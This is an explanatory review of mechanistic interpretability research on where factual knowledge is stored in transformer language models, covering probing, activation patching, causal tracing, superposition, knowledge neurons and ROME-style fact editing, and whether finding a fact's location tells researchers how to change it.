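# Where knowledge sits inside large language models, and whether it can be separated for study

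## What does it mean to say that knowledge is located somewhere in a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next word is. Its developers train it on a huge amount of text, adjusting billions of numbers a little at a time so that the predictions improve. Nobody writes facts into those numbers, but a trained model will complete "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", so the fact must be in the network in some form. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on the inner workings of neural networks, says that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

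Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine a network's internals to work out how it arrives at its outputs. Some look for the part that holds a given piece of knowledge, which might be a single fact, a skill, or a model of an outside system such as a board game. If such a part exists, they could study it apart from everything else the network does, and perhaps correct or delete it. But "this fact is here" can mean several things, and an experiment that supports one meaning may have no bearing on the others. Much of the disagreement over whether knowledge is localised comes from this ambiguity.

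### One fact on its way through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and the easiest way to learn a transformer's parts is to follow one prompt through it. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) follows prompts like "Beats Music is owned by", where the right next word is "Apple", through two older models, GPT-2 (48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (28 layers, 6 billion parameters). It uses about 1,200 prompts for each model.

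The model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. These two models have a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and a rare name like Pietro Mennea falls into four of them (Piet, ro, Men, nea). For each token the model looks up a vector, meaning a list of numbers. That vector starts off the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. In each layer the update is

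new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

so the vector at the end equals the one at the start plus everything that the layers have added on the way.

The attention output comes from several heads, each of which copies information from earlier token positions to the current one. A head scores each position by comparing a "query" vector at the current position with a "key" vector at that position, then adds up "value" vectors in proportion to the scores. Information moves between positions only through heads, while the MLP layer processes each position separately. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains the MLP layer as a kind of lookup. Each neuron has one list of weights that detects a pattern and another that it writes to the residual stream, adding more of it the more strongly the pattern matches.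 After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Because the heads and MLP layers all contribute by addition, the score for "Apple" splits into a share from each of them, leaving aside a rescaling step.

A search for where knowledge is in a language model could examine its weights or its activations. Training sets the weights, also called parameters, and they stay the same for every input. The network computes the activations as it processes a particular input. A model that can name the owner of Beats Music whenever it is asked must have that fact in its weights. When a prompt mentions the company, some information about the fact also appears in the activations.

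Geva and colleagues found roughly three stages. In the early layers, the vector at the last token of the subject ("Music") accumulates information about the subject. They showed this by applying the model's final matrix to vectors from the middle of the network, which gives an approximate list of the tokens each vector makes most likely. For "Iron Man" at layer 40 of GPT-2, the list included Marvel, Ultron, Avenger, armor and Stark. In the later layers, close to half of the top 50 tokens were words from Wikipedia passages about the subject, compared with about 4% for the average of the subject's starting vectors. The early MLP layers add most of this information. Switching off ten of them in a row cut the share of related words by about 88%, while switching off attention instead cut it by less than 30%.

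Next, information about the relation ("is owned by") reaches the final position. Blocking the final position's attention to the non-subject tokens lowered the probability of the right answer by 35 to 45%. Somewhat later, attention heads bring the answer itself to that position, and blocking attention to the subject tokens at that stage lowered the probability by up to 60%. The heads also help select the answer. In the subject's own vector, the right attribute ranked around 1,000th among all tokens on average, and the attention update put it first. For about 30% of these events in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J, a head's own weights contained the link between subject and attribute. So even in this fairly simple account, a fact like the one about Beats Music is located in early MLP layers and, quite often, also in the weights of a late attention head.

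Newer work suggests that a fact does not sit in one particular layer. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) reports experiments on two more recent models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, using 2,000 factual prompts for each, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". For each prompt, the researchers looked for a set of layers that was enough to process the subject, "Angela Merkel" in this case, and from which no layer could be removed. They gave the skipped layers activations from a prompt about someone else, such as Bill Gates. These sets, or paths, averaged 5.9 steps in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen, counting the starting vector, and many of them skipped layers. For about 80% of the prompts, a second, deeper and longer path also produced the right answer. It is unclear whether the model ever uses these second paths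 when nobody is interfering with it.

### Probing, patching and ablation

Almost all the evidence in this field comes from three kinds of experiment.

A probe is a simple function, usually linear, that a researcher trains to predict some fact from a network's activations. To find out whether a layer encodes the country that a city is in, the researcher runs many city names through the network, saves the activations at that layer, fits the probe on some of the names and tests it on the rest. High accuracy shows that the information is present in a form that a simple function can extract, but not that the network uses it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports experiments on artificial data in which probes recovered a property from a network's activations well above chance even when the property varied at random. A complicated probe may also pick up features that the network never uses,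 a problem that the review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) discusses. One common check is a control task, in which the researcher gives the inputs random labels, trains the same kind of probe to predict them, and subtracts its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. If the difference is small, the probe's success is weak evidence about the network.

Activation patching replaces some activations in one run with those from another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give a simple recipe. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations. Then run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite the output of one MLP layer with the saved version. If the scores shift from "Rome" towards "Paris", that output carries something that distinguishes the two landmarks and affects the answer. Repeating this for every layer gives a map. (Causal tracing,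 a well-known method for locating facts, is a variant that corrupts the prompt with random noise.)

The map only shows what differs between the two prompts. Both are English sentences that call for a place, so it doesn't show which parts of the model handle English or determine that the answer should be a place. With "Il Colosseo è dentro" as the other prompt, the same method would find where the model represents the language. The direction of copying also matters. Copying from a correct run into a corrupted one tests whether a part is enough to restore the answer, while copying from a corrupted run into a correct one tests whether the answer depends on that part. If the answer requires both part A and part B, restoring A alone won't bring it back, but breaking A alone will ruin it. If either part is enough, restoring one works and breaking one has no effect. Copying in only one direction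 can therefore miss some of the parts involved.

In ablation, a blunter method, the researcher deletes or neutralises part of the network, typically by setting its activations to zero or to their average over a dataset, and sees what the network can no longer do. Damage shows that the network relied on that part for something, but not necessarily for the fact in question. The same activations also carry grammar, topic and much else, and zero may be a value that later layers never normally receive. A lack of damage is even harder to interpret. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads that take over when a researcher disables the usual ones, and they cite a measurement in which this compensation offset about 70% of the loss.

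Researchers can also combine a probe with an ablation. If w is the direction that a probe has found in the activation vector h, they replace h with

h − (h·w / |w|²) w

which removes everything that lies along w, and then test the network's behaviour. Barez and colleagues call this causal evidence, with two reservations. The subtraction may take other information with it, and unchanged behaviour may only mean that a second copy exists somewhere else.

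### Why a fact can look scattered and still be compact

Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) offers an explanation based on very small networks. It uses "feature" to mean a property of the input that the network represents. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions in the same space. Training can lead to this when features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely present.

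The original example has five features in two dimensions, but three are enough to show how it works. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) goes through this case. Three arrows of length 1, called A, B and C, lie 120 degrees apart in a plane whose two axes represent two neurons. The network stores a feature by adding its arrow. It reads the feature back by taking the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's arrow and replacing any negative result with zero.

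| Features present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Any two arrows have a dot product of −0.5, which the readout turns into zero, so it recovers a single feature perfectly. When two features are present at once, it recovers each at half strength. When all three are present, they cancel out, and no readout can distinguish this from having no features present. If each feature is rare, such combinations hardly ever occur, and the network can represent three features with two neurons. Some overlap is unavoidable. For d arrows of length 1 in m dimensions, the squared dot products over all ordered pairs of different arrows add up to at least d(d − m)/m. That minimum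 is 1.5 here, and the 120-degree arrangement reaches it.

Neuron 1 responds to all three features and neuron 2 to both B and C, so when the layer is described neuron by neuron, feature B is spread across the whole layer and mixed with the other features. B can also be described as a single direction. Both descriptions are correct, and whether B counts as "localised" depends on which one a researcher chooses.

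A neuron that responds to several features is not proof of superposition. If two features at right angles to each other are turned 45 degrees away from the neuron axes, each neuron responds to both, even though the features do not overlap and turning them back would undo the mixing. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

Shi and colleagues also give an example in which a linear probe misleads. One dimension stores two features, with +1 for the first and −1 for the second. When both features are rare, a readout that treats positive and negative values separately recovers each one almost perfectly, but the best linear readout never explains more than half of the variance. A poor score from a linear probe therefore does not show that the knowledge is absent.

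Researchers have to estimate the arrows in a real network, often with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild activations from a few directions at a time. Sparse autoencoders often find directions that people can interpret. But Shi and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard tests. Being able to describe activations with a few directions is therefore weak evidence by itself that the network computes with those directions.

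### Three meanings of "localised"

Claims that knowledge is localised come in three kinds. Representational localisation means that the knowledge can be read from a small set of units, and the evidence for it is a probe that performs well using only those units. Causal localisation means that intervening on a small set of units changes the behaviour that expresses the knowledge, and the evidence comes from patching or ablation. Editable localisation means that changing a small region of the weights changes the knowledge and leaves the model's other knowledge intact. Supporting this claim requires changing the weights, then testing the model on reworded questions and unrelated facts.

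For Beats Music, the representational claim might be that a probe can predict the owner from the subject's vector at layer 20. The causal claim might be that replacing that vector with the corresponding one from a prompt about YouTube changes the answer from "Apple" to "Google". The editable claim would be that a small update to one MLP layer makes the model name a different owner however the question is worded, while it still correctly names the founder of Apple. Each claim could be true without the others. For example, a probe may read information that no later layer uses, and a weight update may override the answer at a layer that only carries the fact forward.

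Shi and colleagues use a finer scale of six levels for claims about a feature. At the first level, the feature is statistically detectable in the activations. At the last, an explanation predicts the results of experiments it was not fitted to. They caution that one level does not necessarily imply the next. This is also true of the three kinds of localisation.

These claims mean little without a definition of the knowledge, the questions that test it, the units and the size of the part. "The model knows that Apple owns Beats Music" could mean that it completes one sentence correctly, or that it also answers "Which music companies does Apple own?" Neurons found with a single sentence may have more to do with the sentence than with the fact, so the set of test questions in effect defines the knowledge. The units could be neurons, heads, layers or learned directions, and the conclusion can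 depend on which are used, as in the toy example. A big enough part will contain almost anything. One layer of GPT-2 has about 30 million weights, so "the fact is in this layer" is a much less specific claim than "the fact is in these ten neurons". A small set also needs a matched control of the same size and kind, because the fact has not been located if ten randomly chosen neurons do as well.

### Removing a part, and running it alone

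Separating knowledge from the rest of a network requires more than locating it. A part is removable if a researcher can delete it and the network loses the knowledge in that part but keeps its other abilities. A part is runnable if it still does its work when a researcher takes it out of the network. Researchers may be able to read knowledge from a part that is neither removable nor runnable.

Removing knowledge can fail in two ways. The knowledge may survive because the network has another copy of it or another route to it, as Hochman and colleagues found for most of their prompts. Deletion may also damage something else, as the three arrows show. Feature A lies entirely along neuron 1, and the readout recovers it perfectly whenever it is present alone. Setting neuron 1 to zero removes A, but it also shrinks B's vector from (−0.5, 0.87) to (0, 0.87), which lowers B's reading from 1 to 0.75.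 C's reading falls by the same amount, even though the deletion targeted exactly A's direction and neither B nor C is related to A.

Reading knowledge from part of a model with a probe doesn't show that the part can run alone. A probe usually reads an activation vector, which outside the network is just a list of numbers about one subject in one prompt. The MLP layers that computed the vector and the attention heads that would pick out the answer remain in the network. Sometimes the vector is not enough even with the later layers in place. Hochman and colleagues supplied the finished subject vector to all the later layers while the earlier ones held activations for a different subject. Llama failed to give the right answer in 44.5% of cases, and Qwen in 56%.

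Some researchers test a kind of self-sufficiency. They pick out a circuit, a subset of the network's components and the connections between them, and replace the activations everywhere else with those from a corrupted prompt. If the behaviour survives, they call the circuit sufficient. But the rest of the network is still supplying activations, from a prompt that may share the original's language and sentence form, so a circuit can pass this test and still fail when run alone. Even on this easier test, results are partial. Barez and colleagues write that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in a behaviour, and is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once.

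A part of a model can be removable without being able to run on its own. Deleting the attention heads that carry a subject's attributes to the final position could wipe out the model's recall of many facts, but those heads couldn't recall anything without the layers that prepare the subject's vector. A part might also run well outside the network without being removable, because the network has a backup for it or because other abilities depend on the same weights.

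## Where are single facts held, and does finding the place show how to change them?

Researchers began looking for single facts in the MLP layers, which hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters. By 2022 they could find layers that mattered for a fact and rewrite the fact there. Later experiments cast serious doubt on whether a successful edit shows that the fact was in the edited layer, because edits also worked in places where there was no sign of the fact.

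### MLP layers as key-value memories

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that an MLP layer works like a memory with keys and values. Leaving out constant terms, the layer computes

MLP(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

where x is the incoming vector and f replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of K is a key, the pattern that one neuron detects, and the matching row of V is the value that the neuron writes to the residual stream. (These keys and values have nothing to do with the ones in attention heads.)

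To find out what the keys match, the researchers sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. For each key, they collected the 25 pieces of training text that matched it best and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. In the lower layers the patterns were mostly shallow, such as text ending in the word "substitutes". In the upper layers more of them concerned meaning, such as text about TV shows. For up to 3.5% of keys in the upper layers, the next word the value ranked highest was the word that actually came next in the key's best-matching text, compared with 0.0004% expected by chance.

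But "text about TV shows" isn't a fact, and the layer's output rarely came from a single memory. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from that of every neuron in it. So an MLP layer may work like a memory without having a separate slot for each fact.

The 2025 paper *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* gives a simple example of how a slot could hold a fact. If one neuron represented the Golden Gate Bridge and another, in the layer's output, represented "in San Francisco", a single large weight between them would encode the fact. Superposition makes it doubtful that many real neurons each represent just one thing. The paper also describes MLP layers as the main place where models add information about a subject, so the view of these layers as memory is still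 current.

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, went looking for the slots themselves. They used BERT, a 12-layer model that fills in blanks, and gave it prompts like "The capital of Ireland is ___". To score a neuron, they raised its activation from zero to its normal value a in 20 steps and measured how strongly the probability P of the right answer responded at each step:

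score = a × (average of dP/dw as the activation w rises from 0 to a)

Neurons found with a single prompt might respond to its wording rather than to the fact. The researchers therefore used about nine phrasings of each fact and kept only the neurons that scored highly for most of them. This left about four "knowledge neurons" per fact, out of nearly 37,000. Two facts with the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.2 of these neurons on average, and facts with different relations shared almost none. Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Changing neurons that the researchers chose only for being highly active made almost no difference.

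The figure of four neurons per fact partly reflects the researchers' choice of cutoff, which they adjusted until the average for each relation fell between two and five. The experiment shows that a few neurons have an unusually large influence on an answer, but not how many others contribute. Even after a 29% drop in probability, the right answer will often still be the most likely one. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites an evaluation in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer in 1.7% to 48% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

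### Causal tracing

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used causal tracing, a form of activation patching that runs the model three times, to look for where single facts are held.

In the clean run, the model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", and the researchers save all its activations. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the starting vectors of the subject tokens ("The Space Needle"), obscuring the subject so that the model usually gets the answer wrong. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one saved activation, at one token position and one layer, and the model computes the remaining steps from there.

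Suppose the probability of "Seattle" is 0.9 in the clean run, 0.1 in the corrupted run and 0.5 in the restored run. The total effect of the noise is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The indirect effect of the restored activation is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, half of what the noise removed. Repeating the restored run for every position and layer gives a map of where the fact passes through the network.

Meng and colleagues made such maps for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Activations in the late layers at the end of the prompt had a large effect, as expected just before the prediction. The new finding was a second important site, at the last token of the subject in the middle layers. Restoring a single activation there, at layer 15, brought back 8.7 points. Restoring only the MLP contributions at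 that token brought back up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for only the attention contributions.

They also tested whether the MLP layers process the subject or only pass it along. They restored an early activation at the last subject token while keeping the later MLP outputs at that token corrupted. Restoring activations in the lowest layers then no longer had an effect, so the information in them must pass through later MLP layers before it can help the model recall the fact. Keeping the attention outputs corrupted instead had no comparable effect.

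From this they proposed that the middle MLP layers look up facts about the subject at its last token, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any fact could be stored equally well in any one of the middle layers. Causal tracing alone can't establish either claim, because it intervenes on activations and a stored fact must be in the weights, so the natural next step was to change some weights.

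### Writing a new fact into one matrix

The editing method in the same paper, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes one matrix, W, the second of the two in an MLP layer. It treats W as a memory that takes in a key k and returns a value Wk. Making the model place the Space Needle in Paris requires a key that represents the Space Needle and a value that makes the model answer "Paris".

For the key, they run the model on short random texts that end in "Space Needle" and average the activations that reach W at the last token. For the value, they search for an output vector v that makes the model complete the prompt with "Paris". The search also penalises any v that changes how the model completes "Space Needle is a", since the aim is to move the landmark without turning it into something else. Then they update the matrix:

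W′ = W + L(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where L = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Here C = KKᵀ, with the keys from a sample of Wikipedia text as the columns of K. It records which directions ordinary keys lie in. Multiplying W′ by k makes the denominator cancel, which leaves Wk + (v − Wk) = v, so the edited matrix returns exactly the new value. For any other key q, the output changes by

(v − Wk) × (kᵀC⁻¹q) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The second factor measures how much q overlaps with k, adjusted for how common each direction is. An edit therefore leaves another fact unchanged only if this overlap is zero.

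In a two-dimensional example, W and C are both the identity matrix, k = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1). Before the edit, the matrix returns every key unchanged. The edit uses L = (−1, 1), which makes the rows of W′ (0, 0) and (1, 1). The key (1, 0) now returns (0, 1), as intended, and the key (0, 1) still returns itself. But the key (0.6, 0.8) overlaps with k, so its output changes from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1.4).

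The matrix C can protect a key like this from the edit if the key is common. Suppose the sample of text contains the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) once each, and (0.6, 0.8) nine times. The last column shows the results of the same edit with this sample.

| Key | Output before the edit | Output after, C = identity | Output after, (0.6, 0.8) common |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited key | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
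| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.64, 0.36) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) | (0.51, 0.89) |

The edit now barely changes the output for the common key, but it does change the output for the rare key (0, 1). With only two dimensions, the edit has to disturb something. Real layers have thousands of dimensions and many more keys, so the damage is more spread out, but overlapping keys are still a problem for the same reason that overlapping features are in superposition.

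On a standard test with 10,000 facts, ROME made GPT-2 XL give the new answer 99.8% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer reached 99.6%, so changing the answer to one question is easy. It is harder to make the change hold when the question is reworded while leaving similar facts unchanged. Meng and colleagues report that ROME did both on a set of false statements they had written for the test, and that each of the other methods they tried did one at the expense of the other.

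Several of the same researchers soon extended ROME with MEMIT, which can write many facts at once and spreads each change over several layers. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) groups MEMIT with two later methods, PMET and AlphaEdit, as descendants of ROME that rely on the same finding about early and middle MLP layers. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* applies ROME to a model that isn't a transformer. The Mamba researchers edited several matrices, for example to make the model say that Emmanuel Macron is the president of England. ROME's algebra needs only a matrix that maps keys to values, and it is the same whether or not that matrix held the original fact.

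### Does tracing find the best layer to edit?

ROME's designers chose which layer to edit by averaging causal traces over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) traced 652 facts that GPT-J gets right. ROME and MEMIT edit this model within layers 4 to 9, but many of the individual facts had their strongest traces elsewhere, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, editing that fact should work best in the layers where its trace is strongest.

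To test this, the researchers edited each fact separately at nine different layers. They scored every edit by how far it raised the probability p of the new, false answer, as a share of the greatest possible rise:

rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

An edit that raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.98 scores 0.96/0.98, or about 0.98. The researchers then compared each score with the tracing effect for the same fact at the same layer.

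At layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation was −0.13, so edits did slightly worse on the facts with the strongest traces there. At most other layers it was close to zero. In regressions on the edit scores, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation, the tracing effect explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%. Someone who already knows which layer works well on average therefore gains almost nothing from tracing the particular fact.

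These percentages exaggerate the contrast somewhat. ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain, and much of the layer's apparent importance probably comes from ROME's failures at the last layer. But the result doesn't depend on this, since Hase and colleagues found the same pattern with GPT-2 XL, a second dataset, a second method of localisation, three more editing methods, and scores for rewordings and for neighbouring facts. They also tried erasing facts and strengthening them. Across all combinations of task and method, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than about 3 percentage points.

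Tracing did best on a task that the researchers designed to resemble it, in which they added noise to the subject and edited the model to give the right answer anyway. Even on that task, tracing explained only an extra 3%.

The main defence of causal tracing is that it shows which activations carry a fact in an unedited model, while an editing experiment shows where a change to the weights can override the answer. Hase and colleagues make this point themselves, and they don't regard tracing as useless. Tracing drew attention to the last token of the subject, and ROME does work better on average when it targets that token than when it targets others. The defence is reasonable, but if the two methods measure different things, a successful edit can't confirm what tracing found, as ROME was originally meant to do.

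It is still odd that an edit can succeed at a layer that doesn't seem to hold the fact. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact but only some happen to, which is similar to the earlier conjecture about the middle layers. The evidence for this flexibility is mixed. Meng and colleagues cite work in which reordering a transformer's layers made little difference, but Hase and colleagues cite work in which it did great damage.

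### Edits at randomly chosen places

Wang and Veitch tested the logic of editing more directly in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025). They studied truthfulness, a model's tendency to give true answers to questions that people often get wrong, in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. They started from an existing method that trains a probe on each head to tell true answers from false ones and selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. The method then changes the output of those heads by adding a vector that points from the average activation for false answers towards the average for true ones.

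The evidence for localisation looked strong at first. Adding vectors to the 16 selected heads made the model's answers more truthful while keeping them informative. Doing the same to random sets of 16 heads, which most researchers would accept as a good control, often had no noticeable effect.

But the vectors came from the same activations that the probes had used, so heads with poor probes also got poor vectors, and the random heads might have failed because of bad edits. Wang and Veitch looked for the best edit at each location by training the model on pairs of true and false answers while allowing changes only at the chosen heads. With these edits, the 16 selected heads did about as well as training without the restriction to a few heads, and in many cases the random sets of 16 did too.

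They then tried single heads. Of 24 picked at random, five worked as well as the full training, and none of the five had an accurate probe. If that proportion held across the model, roughly 200 heads would each be enough to control truthfulness, so it makes little sense to call any one of them the place where truthfulness is held.

The selected heads did keep a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, where the model ranks fixed answers instead of writing its own, so they may have some connection with truthfulness that the edits didn't reveal. Truthfulness is also a broad tendency, and a single fact could well be more compact. Still, the problem also applies to ROME, which searches for whatever vector makes the rest of the model output "Paris". That search could succeed at a layer that never held anything about the Space Needle. A successful edit proves that a change at this place is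 enough to control the answer. To support the stronger claim that the knowledge was there, researchers would at least have to show that equally well-optimised edits of the same size fail elsewhere.

### Recall takes several steps

These results are less puzzling if recalling a fact takes several steps, since an edit at any necessary step could change the outcome. Geva and colleagues, studying prompts like "Beats Music is owned by", had already divided recall into two steps, in which the model first enriches the subject's vector and attention later extracts the answer. To test whether the second step depends on the first, they replaced the subject's vectors with versions from earlier layers, and the rate at which attention extracted the answer fell by up to 50%. Enrichment clearly matters, but much of the recall survived without it.

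Activation patching overwrites an activation, which erases everything that earlier layers put there, so a researcher can't easily tell a part that looks up a fact from a part that passes it along. Dynamic weight grafting, a technique from 2025, avoids this problem by swapping weights instead. It uses two copies of a model, one of which has been trained further on new facts, such as which actors starred together in a film. As the original copy processes a prompt, it uses the trained copy's weights at some token positions and its own at the others. If it then gives the new answer, the trained weights at those positions were enough to supply the fact.

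In four models with 1 to 2.8 billion parameters, borrowing the weights at two positions, the first actor's name and the last token of the prompt, recovered nearly all of the new knowledge. Borrowing them everywhere else recovered almost none. In some cases, one of the two positions was enough. These results suggest an enrichment pathway that adds the fact while the model processes the name, and a recall pathway that retrieves it just before the answer. The recall pathway depends on the MLP layers near the end of the network and on the matrices through which attention heads write their output. Without those matrices, the share of prompts with the right name among the model's top five guesses fell by 29% in one model and 41% in another.

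When the new facts came from ordinary Wikipedia articles about films, each pathway alone recovered less of the knowledge, though the two together still recovered most of it. These results all concern facts learned during a short period of extra training. Facts that appear thousands of times in a model's main training data might be stored differently.

Hochman and colleagues tested facts that Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B had learned in their main training, and found second paths for about 80% of them. These experiments cover only the enrichment stage, which itself takes several steps. Averaged over facts, the subject's vector was ready by about layer 5 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen. On the second paths it was ready much later, at about layers 14 and 18. For roughly a third of the prompts, joining the beginning of the first path to the end of the second still gave the right answer.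 The search tried only a small share of the possible combinations, so there are probably more routes than it found.

Hochman and colleagues use this to explain the mismatch between tracing and editing. Several layers must transform the subject's vector before the answer is available, so an edit can succeed by interfering with any transformation the answer needs, even at a layer other than the one where the fact enters. The explanation fits the evidence well, but they didn't test it by editing the layers on the paths they found.

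A path's apparent depth also depends on the experiment. When the researchers stopped feeding the skipped layers information about the wrong subject, the second paths kept about the same number of steps but ended three or four layers later. That is a reason to be careful with statements like "the model retrieves this fact at layer 14".

### Is it the fact that changes, or the sentence?

Finding or editing a fact in a model using one sentence doesn't guarantee that the result will hold for other wordings of the fact or for what follows from it. A person who learns that an office has moved, by contrast, can say where it is however the question is worded, and can work out that the old directions are wrong.

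Dai and colleagues chose their knowledge neurons on the assumption that different phrasings of a fact share the neurons that express it. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested this assumption in GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They identified neurons separately for each phrasing and calculated a consistency score, which is the number of neurons found for more than one phrasing divided by the number found for at least one. If three phrasings give the sets {a, b}, {b, c} and {d, e}, only b is found more than once, so the score is 1/5.

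The researchers used three methods to find the neurons and set a minimum score for calling a fact consistent. In Llama 3, 77% of facts scored below that minimum with all three methods, compared with 55% in Llama 2 and 42% in GPT-2, which are older models. These percentages depend on the minimum chosen, but even the facts above it had an average score of less than 0.2 in Llama 3.

Low scores might only mean that methods for finding neurons are unreliable, so Chen and colleagues also tried to erase facts by setting the relevant weights to zero. The table gives the results for Llama 3. Higher is better in the first three columns of numbers. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text.

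| Facts | Neurons erased | Original wording | Rewordings | Unrelated questions | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | For one phrasing | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 4% |
| Inconsistent | For one phrasing | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Consistent | For all phrasings | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 18% |
| Inconsistent | For all phrasings | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |

When a fact is inconsistent, erasing the neurons for one phrasing hardly affects the others. Erasing the neurons for every phrasing affects them all, but also damages unrelated knowledge and doubles the model's perplexity. So the low scores aren't just noise from the search. Chen and colleagues conclude that these neurons are associated with a question more than with a fact, and that attention helps select which of them the model uses for a given wording.

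Knowledge neurons aren't specific to facts either. Niu and colleagues applied Dai and colleagues' method to grammar and found two neurons in BERT that track whether a noun is singular or plural. The method identified one of them for every pair of "these" or "those" with a plural noun. Setting that neuron to zero made words like "both" and "several" less likely, as expected if it represents the plural. But it also made "scattered" less likely, and that word often comes before plural nouns but doesn't have to. This suggests that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together, not the grammatical rule. Erasing such neurons reversed the model's choice between the right and wrong form in at most 5.2% of cases.

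Niu and colleagues argue that MLP layers store only patterns in how words appear, not knowledge. Their experiments don't support a conclusion that strong, because a model could keep grammar and facts in the same kind of neuron, and both could still count as knowledge. But the results show that the method fails to separate facts from other regularities in text, so it can't justify the name "knowledge neuron".

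The hardest test of an edit is whether the model's other answers change to match what the new fact implies. If a researcher edits a model to give Harvard instead of Trinity College as Watts Humphrey's university, it should also give Boston instead of Dublin as the city where he studied. Niu and colleagues report that in an earlier evaluation of several editing methods, the edits held for about 90% of rewordings but only about 50% of implied facts like this one.

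They then ran two tests of their own with ROME. In the first, they changed the capital of Canada to Rome in GPT-2 XL. The edited model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still gave Ottawa as the capital of Canada when the sentence began with "Ottawa", and it still gave Rome as the capital of Italy. In the second, they edited the model to recommend a lawyer for a toothache, but it still recommended a dentist for tooth pain.

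The update formula explains the first failure. The edit links the key for "Canada" to a new value, but a prompt that begins "Ottawa is the capital of" doesn't mention Canada, so the model never looks up that key. The second failure is similar, as "tooth pain" evidently produces a key that overlaps too little with the one for "toothache". In both cases the edit changed the value for a single key, as designed, so it met the condition for editable localisation for one sentence but not for the fact.

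Editing may not cause all of this, since models also have trouble with questions that reverse a fact they learned in ordinary training. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) finds that models can't always recall facts they have encoded, and that recall gets harder when a question departs from the form in which the model learned the fact. In the strongest models it tested, the most popular facts were only about 5 percentage points more likely than rare ones to be encoded, but the gap in direct recall, without any reasoning first, was far larger.

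This evidence comes from the models' answers, so it doesn't show where any fact is held. But it matters for the search because the localisation and editing experiments used models with no more than about 8 billion parameters, and smaller models are more likely not to have encoded a rare fact at all. In a frontier model, a wrong answer is weak evidence that the fact is missing from the weights. Similarly, if an edited model stops giving the old answer to one question, the old fact may still be in the weights, and a different question could bring it out.

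## When does a network contain a model of the world?

A network can keep a fact such as the capital of Canada in its weights because the fact is the same in every prompt. The position in a board game changes with every move, so a network tracking the game has to work out the position from the moves so far and hold it in its activations. Researchers call an internal state like this a world model if the network uses it and it mirrors the structure of whatever produced the data.

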